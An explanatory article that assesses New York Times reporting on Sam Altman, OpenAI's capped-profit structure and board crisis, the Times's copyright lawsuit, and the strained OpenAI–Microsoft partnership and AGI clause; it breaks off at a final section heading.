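# New York Times coverage of Sam Altman, OpenAI's structure and its ties to Microsoft

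## What should a reader know about OpenAI, Microsoft and The New York Times?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its largest backer and main supplier of computing power. The New York Times (the Times) has reported on the dealings between the two companies since then, and has been suing both since December 2023. It is hard to follow the coverage without knowing something about OpenAI's odd legal structure, or to judge it without knowing something about the lawsuit.

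### A nonprofit with a company inside it

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do anything a human mind can, and its stated mission is to see that AGI benefits all of humanity. But AI research needed more and more computing power, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell to pay for it. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) said it expected to need billions of dollars and knew of no existing legal structure that suited both fundraising and the mission.

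Each investor agrees with OpenAI in advance on a cap, which limits what an investment can pay out to a multiple of the original sum. The investor keeps the returns up to the cap, and everything beyond it goes to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million, the figure TechCrunch used when the news broke, can receive at most $1 billion. If that stake eventually pays $1.5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $500 million. If it pays $900 million, the nonprofit gets nothing from that stake.

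The cap of 100 times applied only to first-round investors. OpenAI said in July 2019 that Microsoft was not part of that round and that later investors would have different caps, as Fortune (2019) reported. Those later caps were negotiated, and by 2021 Altman was describing them as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Even a much lower multiple can be generous when the investment is large. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues in a July 2019 email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it constrained anyone much. GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

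The nonprofit's board, rather than investors, controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The board could therefore dismiss Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft. OpenAI kept its capped-profit form until it restructured in October 2025.

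### What Microsoft paid and what it got

In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology, until OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI got cash and access to very large computers.

Microsoft also got a veto over major decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire cites, decisions such as a merger or a change of corporate structure needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. OpenAI therefore could not reorganise itself without Microsoft's consent, even though Microsoft had no seat on the board. Musk's side chose these exhibits to support its own case, so they are a partial record, but a Microsoft executive confirmed under oath that the approval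 rights covered a restructuring.

A further investment of up to $2 billion followed in March 2021, which the companies did not disclose until January 2023, when Microsoft announced another $10 billion, bringing the total to $13 billion. The Times reported in October 2024 that Microsoft "had already pumped" this sum into OpenAI, which was slightly off because Microsoft had promised the full amount but not yet paid all of it. Later that month Microsoft gave a figure for its investment for the first time, in a filing that GeekWire quoted as listing "total funding commitments of $13 billion". By the end of September 2025, Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

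### The main articles

Cade Metz, who covers AI for the Times, wrote or co-wrote much of the central reporting. Mike Isaac, Erin Griffith, Karen Weise and Tripp Mickle are the other names that recur. These are the articles to know at the outset:

- **22 July 2019.** Metz, *With $1 Billion From Microsoft, an A.I. Lab Wants to Mimic the Brain*, on the first Microsoft deal. The full text is also in The Sunday Guardian's *With $1 billion from Microsoft*.
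- **31 March 2023.** Metz, *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, a long profile of Altman, which the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted.
- **20 November 2023.** *How Microsoft’s Satya Nadella Kept the ‘Best Bromance in Tech’ Alive*, on the part that Microsoft's chief executive played after Altman's dismissal.
- **9 December 2023.** Mickle, Metz, Isaac and Weise, *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a reconstruction of the dismissal.
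- **19 October 2024.** Metz, Isaac and Griffith, *Microsoft and OpenAI 'Bromance' Begins to Fray*, on the front page. The online headline was *Microsoft and OpenAI’s Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*.
- **1 December 2026.** A report on the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation, as the original nonprofit is now called, which readers can find excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

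The first of these opens in a restaurant, where Altman holds up a phone to show the figure "$1,000,000,000" in the contract. Metz was at the table and told the story again in the 2023 profile. The two versions differ on a minor point, how long Altman had spent negotiating the contract. It was "the last 30 days" in the 2019 version and "the past several months" in the 2023 one.

A gap in the 2019 article matters more. Metz wrote that Altman had remade OpenAI "into a for-profit company" but mentioned neither the profit cap nor the nonprofit board that remained in charge. Someone who had read only that article would have had trouble understanding how a nonprofit's directors could fire the chief executive four years later. Metz fills the gap in the 2023 profile by describing OpenAI as a nonprofit with a for-profit arm and explaining that profits above the cap flow back to the nonprofit.

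### The lawsuit

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. It alleges that they copied millions of its articles without permission to build AI products that compete with it. According to Fortune (2023), it also alleges that Microsoft copied articles verbatim for Bing and used OpenAI's technology to add a trillion dollars to its own value. Besides damages, the Times wants OpenAI to destroy any models and training data based on its copyrighted material, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Times said it had sought an "amicable solution" in talks before the suit but failed to get one, while OpenAI said that the talks were moving forward and that it had no warning of the suit.

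Both companies deny the claims. OpenAI (2024) called the suit "without merit". The defence rests on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. To decide whether copying is fair use, courts weigh its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was taken, and the effect on its market.

Judge Sidney Stein has so far ruled on which claims may go forward, but not on fair use. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in March 2025 he let the main copyright claims proceed and dismissed others, including some under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. One surviving claim is that the companies are liable for infringement by ChatGPT's users. In his written opinion of 4 April, quoted in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), Stein explained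 that the newspapers had supplied many examples of infringing output and pointed to widely publicised cases, which made infringement by users plausible at that early stage. That month, a dozen similar cases were joined in Stein's court.

The dispute over evidence has been bitter. The Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI lost its fight against the order to produce them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million output logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). But in August 2026 Stein refused to let the newspapers allege a deeper role for Microsoft in training OpenAI's models, because they had asked too late (Whitford, 2026, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*).

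On 4 September 2026 all sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Their headline numbers, which PPC Land sets side by side, measure different things. OpenAI counted verbatim reproductions in ChatGPT's output and found 24 in 20 million chat logs, or about one in every 830,000 conversations. The news organisations counted the articles taken as training material, 10.8 million in all. The rarity of verbatim output is not much of a defence if copying for training is itself unlawful, and the number of articles taken matters much less if training is fair use.

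OpenAI relies on two 2025 California decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges found that AI training was fair use. The Times responds that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their work, and that a New York court should instead follow the Supreme Court and its own appeals court. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes both arguments and reports that the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Stein has since accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party. It thinks that training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government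 included, against New York Times*). A split decision along those lines is quite possible. As of early December 2026, Stein had not ruled, and a trial could follow in 2027.

### What the Times discloses, and what OpenAI makes of it

Since the suit began, the Times has mentioned it in a parenthesis in its articles on the two companies. In a November 2025 version, the paper states that it "has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming copyright infringement of news content" related to AI systems, and adds, "The companies have denied those claims." Earlier versions lack the second sentence, including the one in the October 2024 front-page article, which Low (2024) reposted on a blog in *OpenAI, Microsoft's Frayed Alliance Over Leadership, Dependency Reflects Reality*. The parenthesis in that article is also unfortunately placed, directly after a passage about Microsoft engineers who downloaded OpenAI's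 software without following the agreed protocols.

On its running page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the paper of having turned its coverage "into a platform for its legal arguments". It accepts that disclosures are common but objects to how prominently they appear in the middle of stories. This complaint is weak, because a disclosure that readers overlook is of little use, and one or two neutral sentences hardly amount to a platform. The older wording did deserve criticism for including the accusation without a denial, but the later wording fixes this.

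OpenAI's other charge is harder to dismiss. OpenAI says the Times barely covered the two California rulings of 2025, which went against the paper's legal position, while outlets such as the Wall Street Journal reported them fully. If true, that would be evidence of self-interest. But OpenAI gives no count of articles, and the Journal has its own stake because its owner, News Corp, is listed on the same page as an OpenAI partner.

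The rest of OpenAI's commentary is litigation rhetoric. In February 2024 it told the court that the complaint fell short of the paper's "famously rigorous journalistic standards" and that the Times had paid someone to "hack" ChatGPT to produce evidence, though it did not accuse the paper of breaking any anti-hacking law. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the Times's side called this a bizarre description of simply using the product. By October 2026 OpenAI was accusing the paper of seeking "an undeserved payday".

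In June 2025, Altman brought up the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI at a live recording of the Times podcast *Hard Fork*. He asked the hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, whether they would discuss "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". The hosts said that as journalists they had no part in the lawsuit. One of them also joked that it must be hard when someone uses your data in a way you don't want. PC Gamer used the joke in its headline.

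The hosts give the standard answer, that reporters report while the company's executives and lawyers run the lawsuit. That probably describes who does what, but it doesn't fully remove the worry, since reporters know who employs them and the joke suggests at least some sympathy with the employer's case. The separation also matters more now that the paper's lawyers can obtain OpenAI's internal documents. OpenAI makes accusations readily on its page, but it does not allege there that such material reached the newsroom.

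Besides its lawsuit, the Times has a commercial interest in AI. In May 2025 it agreed to license its journalism to Amazon for use in AI products. Amazon competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, so the deal is relevant to this coverage too. The two late-2025 Times disclosures that OpenAI quotes mention the lawsuit but not the Amazon deal, though two examples cannot establish the paper's general practice. Competitors have business ties to OpenAI instead. Axios, for example, ends its report on the case by disclosing a licensing and technology agreement with the company.

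A disclosure shows that a motive exists, but the articles themselves are better evidence of whether it changed a story. Some of that evidence favours the Times. Its scepticism predates the suit. In the July 2019 article, Metz quoted Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, saying that "we are no closer to AGI than we have ever been". The companies also kept talking to the paper after it sued them. Altman supplied a statement for the October 2024 article, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave an interview.

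If the lawsuit has biased the Times's reporting, the paper's errors since December 2023 should also tend to make OpenAI and Microsoft look worse. Readers can check this by comparing articles with contracts and court exhibits that came out later. Omissions are much harder to test this way, because a story that editors decided not to run leaves nothing to compare.

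## How did the Times portray Sam Altman?

The Times's main portrait of Altman appeared on 31 March 2023, less than eight months before OpenAI's board fired him. Metz (2023), in *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, drew on several conversations, from a 2019 dinner where Altman held up the Microsoft contract on a phone to a recent walk around his ranch in Napa. The article came at an awkward time for OpenAI, because that week more than a thousand AI experts and technology leaders had asked it and other companies to pause work on systems like ChatGPT, and Italy had just temporarily banned the chatbot.

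### A man in the middle

Metz writes that some people expect AI to bring utopia, some expect it to destroy humanity, and some think both groups wildly overrate it. Altman "sits calmly in the middle of it all". Much of the article, which the NZ Herald carries in full, develops this portrayal. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says that "if you're equally upsetting both extreme sides, then you're doing something right". Kelly Sims, a venture capitalist who advised OpenAI's board, says that in a single conversation Altman "is both sides of the debate club".

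Altman expresses both sides himself. At the 2019 dinner he called the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, a "project on the scale of OpenAI", but he also wondered aloud whether he was doing something good "or really bad". He also paraphrased the project's leader, Robert Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." That view is convenient for someone in Altman's job because it implies that people bear little blame for building technology that is coming anyway.

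Putting Altman in the middle makes him look moderate, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT while other companies held similar technology back, and was one of the companies that the pause letter asked to stop. The choice of sources adds to this effect. Everyone Metz quotes by name about Altman had worked with him or taught him, while the people who accuse Altman of recklessness appear as "some critics" and "many in the field".

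Altman defended the release by arguing that sharing the technology gradually is safer than perfecting it behind closed doors, because people get time to understand the risks. Metz contrasts this with the critics' view that ChatGPT started a race. Court testimony three years later complicated this defence by indicating that Altman had given his own board no notice of the release. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about this.

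The profile closes with what Metz calls Altman's "grand idea", that OpenAI will capture much of the world's wealth by creating AGI and then hand it out, with the profit cap sending the surplus to the nonprofit. Altman floated figures of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion but did not know how the company would distribute such sums. "I feel like the AGI can help with that," he says in the last line. Metz could have asked who would make OpenAI share the money.

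Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, gives two possible reasons why someone would work on something that "won't make him richer". One is that Altman probably has enough money already, and "the other is that he likes power". The Times used the remark again in December 2023, in a long reconstruction of the firing that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also published as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The article cites "a longtime mentor" for the claim that "a hunger for power" drives Altman more than money does. Graham had not ranked the two motives or mentioned hunger. The article quotes his actual words further down, so an attentive reader could spot the difference.

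### What Altman stood to gain

Altman told Metz on the walk in Napa that he held no stake in OpenAI. Metz wrote that Altman stood to make money from the company only through a salary of about $65,000 a year and a "tiny slice" of an old investment by Y Combinator.

Nothing has come to light to contradict the narrow claim that Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When reports in September 2024 said he was in line for a stake worth billions, he told employees they were "just not true", according to Fortune (2024).

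The word "only" has proved much less accurate. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists the three largest as $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company with no revenue, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Altman had also owned a stake in Reddit worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024. OpenAI signed a content deal with Reddit that May.

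Most of the deals with a known date came after the profile, so Metz can't be faulted for missing them. But Altman testified that in late 2022, before the interview, he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, a company he part-owned, and had vouched for it as a good deal. Metz mentions Altman's early investments in Airbnb, Reddit and Stripe but not Helion. Six months later, New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) put the Helion investment at $375 million. A sentence about it would have helped readers of the profile too, since Graham's puzzle about why Altman would do work that "won't make him richer" depends on that being true.

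Altman's defence is that he stayed out of the decisions. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed an energy agreement in 2024, and that the board approved the final terms with Reddit while other people sat in on the negotiations. Recusal from the final vote can't undo having suggested the deal. It also works best when the remaining decision-makers have nothing at stake. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical advocacy page from October 2026, points out that Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also hold shares in Cerebras, a chip maker with a multibillion-dollar OpenAI contract. Altman's own stake is small, at $3.2 million.

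Helion remains the hardest case. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for information about possible conflicts of interest. It cited reports of a proposed deal that would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. At that price, a $1.7 billion stake would be worth over $10 billion on paper. The committee also cited reports that some OpenAI employees avoided a chat channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. The same month, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings.

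### The escape hatch

Metz reassured readers that there was "an escape hatch" if Altman was wrong about AI, because OpenAI's contracts with investors such as Microsoft let its board shut the technology down at any time.

By November 2023 the board had six members, including Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors, Toner, D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, needed an insider's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever, who later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, was ready to provide it. By Toner's account, the process began when he came to her with serious concerns. On 16 November he and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman. Within days more than 700 of the company's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman had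 his job back by late on 21 November, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who had voted against him to keep a board seat.

The board fired a chief executive but never tried to shut down any technology, so this didn't strictly test the escape hatch. But a shutdown would have threatened the employees' work and the investors' money far more directly than a change of boss, so they would probably have resisted it at least as hard. The closest anyone came to discussing a shutdown was at a meeting on the day of the firing, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty "to allow the company to die". Toner replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

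The Times reported this exchange three weeks later, and Sutskever confirmed its substance under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalled Toner putting it "even more directly than that". He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". So even the directors who fired Altman did not agree on whether to ever let OpenAI fail. Metz correctly described a legal right but made it sound much more dependable than it was.

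### Explaining the firing

The board's only public explanation for firing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". The Times's own explanation changed as its reporters learned more.

The paper's early article *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI*, syndicated in the Deccan Herald, attributed the firing largely to ideology. It said the vote showed the reach of "a philosophical movement devoted to the fear of AI". Emmett Shear, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, cast doubt on this explanation almost immediately, posting that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" (Platformer, *OpenAI's alignment problem*). Shear was new and had the story second-hand, but Toner later gave much the same account. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the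 board and misrepresented things to it, and she rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors (Fortune, 2024).

Within days, the Times published a better account. *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) described more than a year of bickering, Altman's attempt to push Toner out over a research paper, and Sutskever's doubts about Altman's honesty. The Times had obtained an email in which Altman complained about Toner. It also reported, citing three people, that researchers who later founded the rival company Anthropic had tried to get the board to remove Altman in 2021. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, called the Times article the first reporting he had seen that offered even "a glimmer of an explanation".

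The December reconstruction by Mickle, Metz, Isaac and Weise is the most detailed. The reporters interviewed more than 25 people and give the number of sources for many of the contested claims. For example, two people said that Sutskever believed Altman was bad-mouthing the board to executives, and three said that the directors worried Altman was hiding parts of a plan to make AI chips. The article also includes denials. Sources claimed that Sutskever had threatened to quit, which his lawyer called "categorically false".

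Its most damaging story is about Toner's paper, which had praised Anthropic at OpenAI's expense. Altman allegedly told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and McCauley told them that this was "absolutely false". OpenAI responded that Altman remembered the conversations differently. *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, supports the story with a similar account from several people, although both newsrooms may have spoken to the same people.

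Sworn evidence has since confirmed the central claim, that the directors thought Altman was dishonest. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at their request, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, Reuters reported. His testimony deserves extra weight because it went against his own interests. He held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

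The evidence also changes the story in places. The Times wrote that Sutskever took it as a slight when Altman promoted another researcher to his level, which makes him sound mainly hurt. In the deposition, Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". This is probably the same episode. If so, the Times had the event right but missed Sutskever's objection to it. The December article also leaves out that Sutskever had, at least at one point, supported removing Toner, whose paper he considered "not far from obviously inappropriate".

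A larger omission from the Times's reconstruction of those five days was the possible merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he opposed it, but the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief and came to nothing, but the Times should have included them because handing OpenAI to a competitor would have been a far bigger step than replacing its chief executive.

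None of this proves that Altman lied as often as the memo alleged. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he hadn't checked the stories with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied in court fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

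### Mira Murati's part

Murati is almost a bystander in the December article. She learns that she is interim chief executive, can't tell Microsoft why Altman was fired, and soon joins his supporters. The Times revised this account in March 2024, when it reported that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and taken her concerns to the board. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) summarises the article and Murati's angry reply. Murati said the board had asked for her feedback, she had told it only what she had already told Altman, and she had fought the firing "aggressively". She accused former directors of feeding the story to the Times to make her a scapegoat.

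The Times was right about Murati's role in Altman's removal. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which Murati wrote that constant panic "generates chaos and churn". Toner testified that the conversations with Murati had been "a significant factor" in the decision to remove him. Sutskever said he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", which is hard to reconcile with her account that she simply answered a request for feedback.

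But Murati did want Altman back. She was the first to sign the employees' letter, and she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner thought Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". A former director who felt that strongly would have had a motive to talk to reporters, so Murati may well have guessed correctly about the sources, though their grievance doesn't make the story wrong.

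Murati also supplied some of the first-hand evidence that Sutskever lacked. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Futurism reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Safety mattered in the firing, even if no dispute over safety policy caused it, because directors who could not trust what Altman told them could not judge whether OpenAI was being careful.

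The March article also reported that some directors worried about OpenAI's start-up fund, which was created in 2021 and legally owned by Altman. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary. The 2023 profile doesn't mention the fund.

By April 2026, when The New Yorker published its own investigation of Altman, his honesty had become the main subject. Its reporters described about 70 pages of Sutskever's memos on Altman and Brockman, compiled from Slack messages and personnel documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Murati spoke to the magazine on the record. In 2023, Metz had asked whether Altman's optimism about AI was justified, while The New Yorker asked whether his colleagues could believe him. Metz's question was natural before the firing, but The New Yorker's has turned out to matter more for judging how Altman runs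 OpenAI.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists are a loose, mostly online community devoted to clearer thinking. The two groups overlap, and many people in both worry about AI. In the profile, Metz treats them as one "strange, sprawling online community" that came to fear AI would destroy the world. He calls Eliezer Yudkowsky, their best-known writer on the subject, a "self-described AI researcher", but credits him with a key role in creating both OpenAI and its rival DeepMind.

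Writers in these communities complain that such descriptions reduce them to a single fear. Effective altruists also give a lot of money to fight malaria and other diseases of poverty, which the profile does not mention. Metz is fairer in explaining why people who fear AI work at AI companies. Many of them think they understand the danger best and are therefore the right people to build it.

The distrust goes back to June 2020, when the psychiatrist Scott Alexander took down Slate Star Codex, his blog popular with rationalists. Metz was preparing an article about it, and the Times intended to print Alexander's full name. Alexander, who wrote under his first and middle names, said this would endanger him and harm his work with patients. The Times said it aims to give readers accurate and relevant information about influential people. By the time the article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, came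 out in February 2021, Alexander had revealed his full name himself.

Alexander's main complaint then was about a sentence that said he had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray and identified Murray as a writer who had proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that the blog post agreed with Murray about poverty, not race. The objection is strong, because few readers would have guessed this from the sentence.

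The Times's habit of explaining people's actions by the movement they belonged to also weakened its coverage of Altman's firing. In December 2023 it introduced Toner as "part of the effective altruist community that believes AI could one day destroy humanity". It framed the firing as a clash between people alarmed by AI and people excited by it, although many of its own best details were about Altman's honesty. That framing suited OpenAI, whose lawyer asked at Sutskever's deposition about Toner's ties to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, and about that organisation's family connection to Anthropic. Toner's beliefs were fair background, but neither she nor Sutskever gave them as the reason for the vote when they testified.

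## What did the Times report about the strained Microsoft partnership?

On 17 October 2024, eleven months after Altman got his job back, Metz, Isaac and Griffith reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were at odds over money, computing power and staff. OpenAI wanted more cash and computing power than Microsoft would supply. Microsoft had begun to worry about relying on a company whose board could remove its chief executive without warning. The two companies were also renegotiating their contract, so many of the people who knew most about the dispute had a stake in how the Times described it.

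### What the article reported

The reporters interviewed 19 people familiar with the relationship and reviewed documents about OpenAI's computing costs. Business Standard syndicated the opening as *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (2024). Much of the rest appears in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* and Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*. For most claims the article gives the number of people behind them:

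| Claim | Basis given in the article |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was willing to invest more but reconsidered after the board fired Altman | Four people familiar with the talks |
| Nadella said privately that the firing had shocked and concerned him | Five people with knowledge of his comments |
| Microsoft paid at least $650 million to hire most of the staff of Inflection, an OpenAI competitor | Stated as fact |
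| Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman leads Microsoft's effort to replace OpenAI's services | Two people familiar with Microsoft's plans |
| Microsoft agreed to a contract exception in June 2024 that let OpenAI buy computing from Oracle | Six people for the exception, two for the price of roughly $10 billion |
| OpenAI expected to spend at least $5.4 billion on computing in 2024 and $37.5 billion a year by 2029 | Documents |
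| OpenAI employees complain that Microsoft gives them too little computing power | Three people familiar with the relationship |
| Suleyman yelled at an OpenAI employee on a video call | Two people familiar with the call |
| Microsoft will charge OpenAI less for computing under a future contract | One person familiar with the change |
| OpenAI executives see the AGI clause as "a path to a better contract" | One person familiar with the negotiations |

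Altman expressed only gratitude in his statement for the article. Microsoft executive Kevin Scott said the company had "continued to invest in OpenAI at many discrete points," which can be true even if Microsoft also refused OpenAI more money. According to the Times, Altman had asked for billions in the autumn of 2023, and Microsoft held out for months after the firing. By October 2024 it had joined a $6.6 billion funding round alongside Nvidia and MGX, an investment firm controlled by the United Arab Emirates. So Microsoft was still investing, but it no longer wanted to pay for OpenAI's growth by itself.

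### What readers can check

Giving the number of sources for each claim is much better than attributing everything to "people familiar with the matter". Readers can see that the Oracle exception is well supported and that the price cut depends on one person, who couldn't give the exact terms.

But the counts of unnamed sources don't show which company the people worked for or how they knew. Someone "familiar with the relationship" could be an OpenAI engineer, a Microsoft lawyer or an investor in either company. Five people with knowledge of Nadella's private comments might all have heard about them from the same colleague.

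The sources' motives are the other difficulty. OpenAI was asking for more computing power and for freedom to buy it elsewhere, and a public complaint that Microsoft supplied too little helped with both. The remark about the AGI clause worked as a warning to Microsoft, whichever side it came from. Readers could confirm that the clause existed, because OpenAI had publicly described the limit on Microsoft's licence, but not what OpenAI's executives privately hoped to do with it.

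The Times reported that some OpenAI staff complained about Suleyman yelling on a video call because he thought OpenAI was too slow to deliver new technology. Aaron Holmes of The Information later described what was probably the same call, citing someone who was present and two other Microsoft employees who had been briefed on it. In his account, Suleyman wanted OpenAI to explain how its o1 model worked through a problem before answering, and was annoyed that OpenAI hadn't provided the documentation. The call clearly went badly, but Holmes's account makes Suleyman look less like a bully than the complaint in the Times does, and more like a customer who wasn't getting what his company had paid for.

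Semafor reported on this quarrel before the Times did. Its June 2024 article *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* said that Suleyman had been examining OpenAI's secret algorithms, to which Microsoft held rights, and that some people at OpenAI resented it.

The cost figures are better supported because they came from documents. But the $37.5 billion for 2029 is a forecast, and readers could not tell what assumptions were behind it or who it was written for.

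### How the AGI clause worked

Microsoft's 2019 licence lasted only until OpenAI built AGI. OpenAI hinted at this limit when it announced the deal, saying it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from that announcement to the clause's end. The limit was five years old when the Times wrote about it in 2024, but the article added the claim that OpenAI's executives now wanted to use it against Microsoft.

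The decision was up to OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no vote. The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The public learned this definition only in May 2026, when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, as The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The Times's description of AGI as "a machine that matches the power of the human brain" is easier to picture but omits the economic test.

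Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology if the board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, but accounts differ on the extent of the loss. The Times wrote that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technologies, while GeekWire, working from court filings, wrote that it would lose access to future models. GeekWire's narrower reading fits better with a licence for pre-AGI technology. Either outcome would have hurt Microsoft badly, because it had built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models.

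The Times reported that the clause was there to stop a company like Microsoft from misusing such a powerful machine. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. As the models improved and Microsoft came to depend on them, the clause became valuable to OpenAI even if the board never invoked it. For example, if Microsoft valued future access at $100 billion and saw a 5 percent chance of losing it, it would make sense to give up as much as $5 billion in other terms to remove the risk. OpenAI could offer to soften the clause in return for cheaper computing, a smaller revenue share or more freedom to use other clouds.

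The October 2024 article left out a term that weakened this threat. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a second test in 2023, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024, so its board would have had trouble claiming that AGI was close. The board still had some room to argue, since the systems only had to be capable of earning the money. Microsoft evidently still saw the clause as a risk despite the profit test, because it spent much of 2025 trying to get the clause removed.

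### From the 2025 deal to the end of the clause

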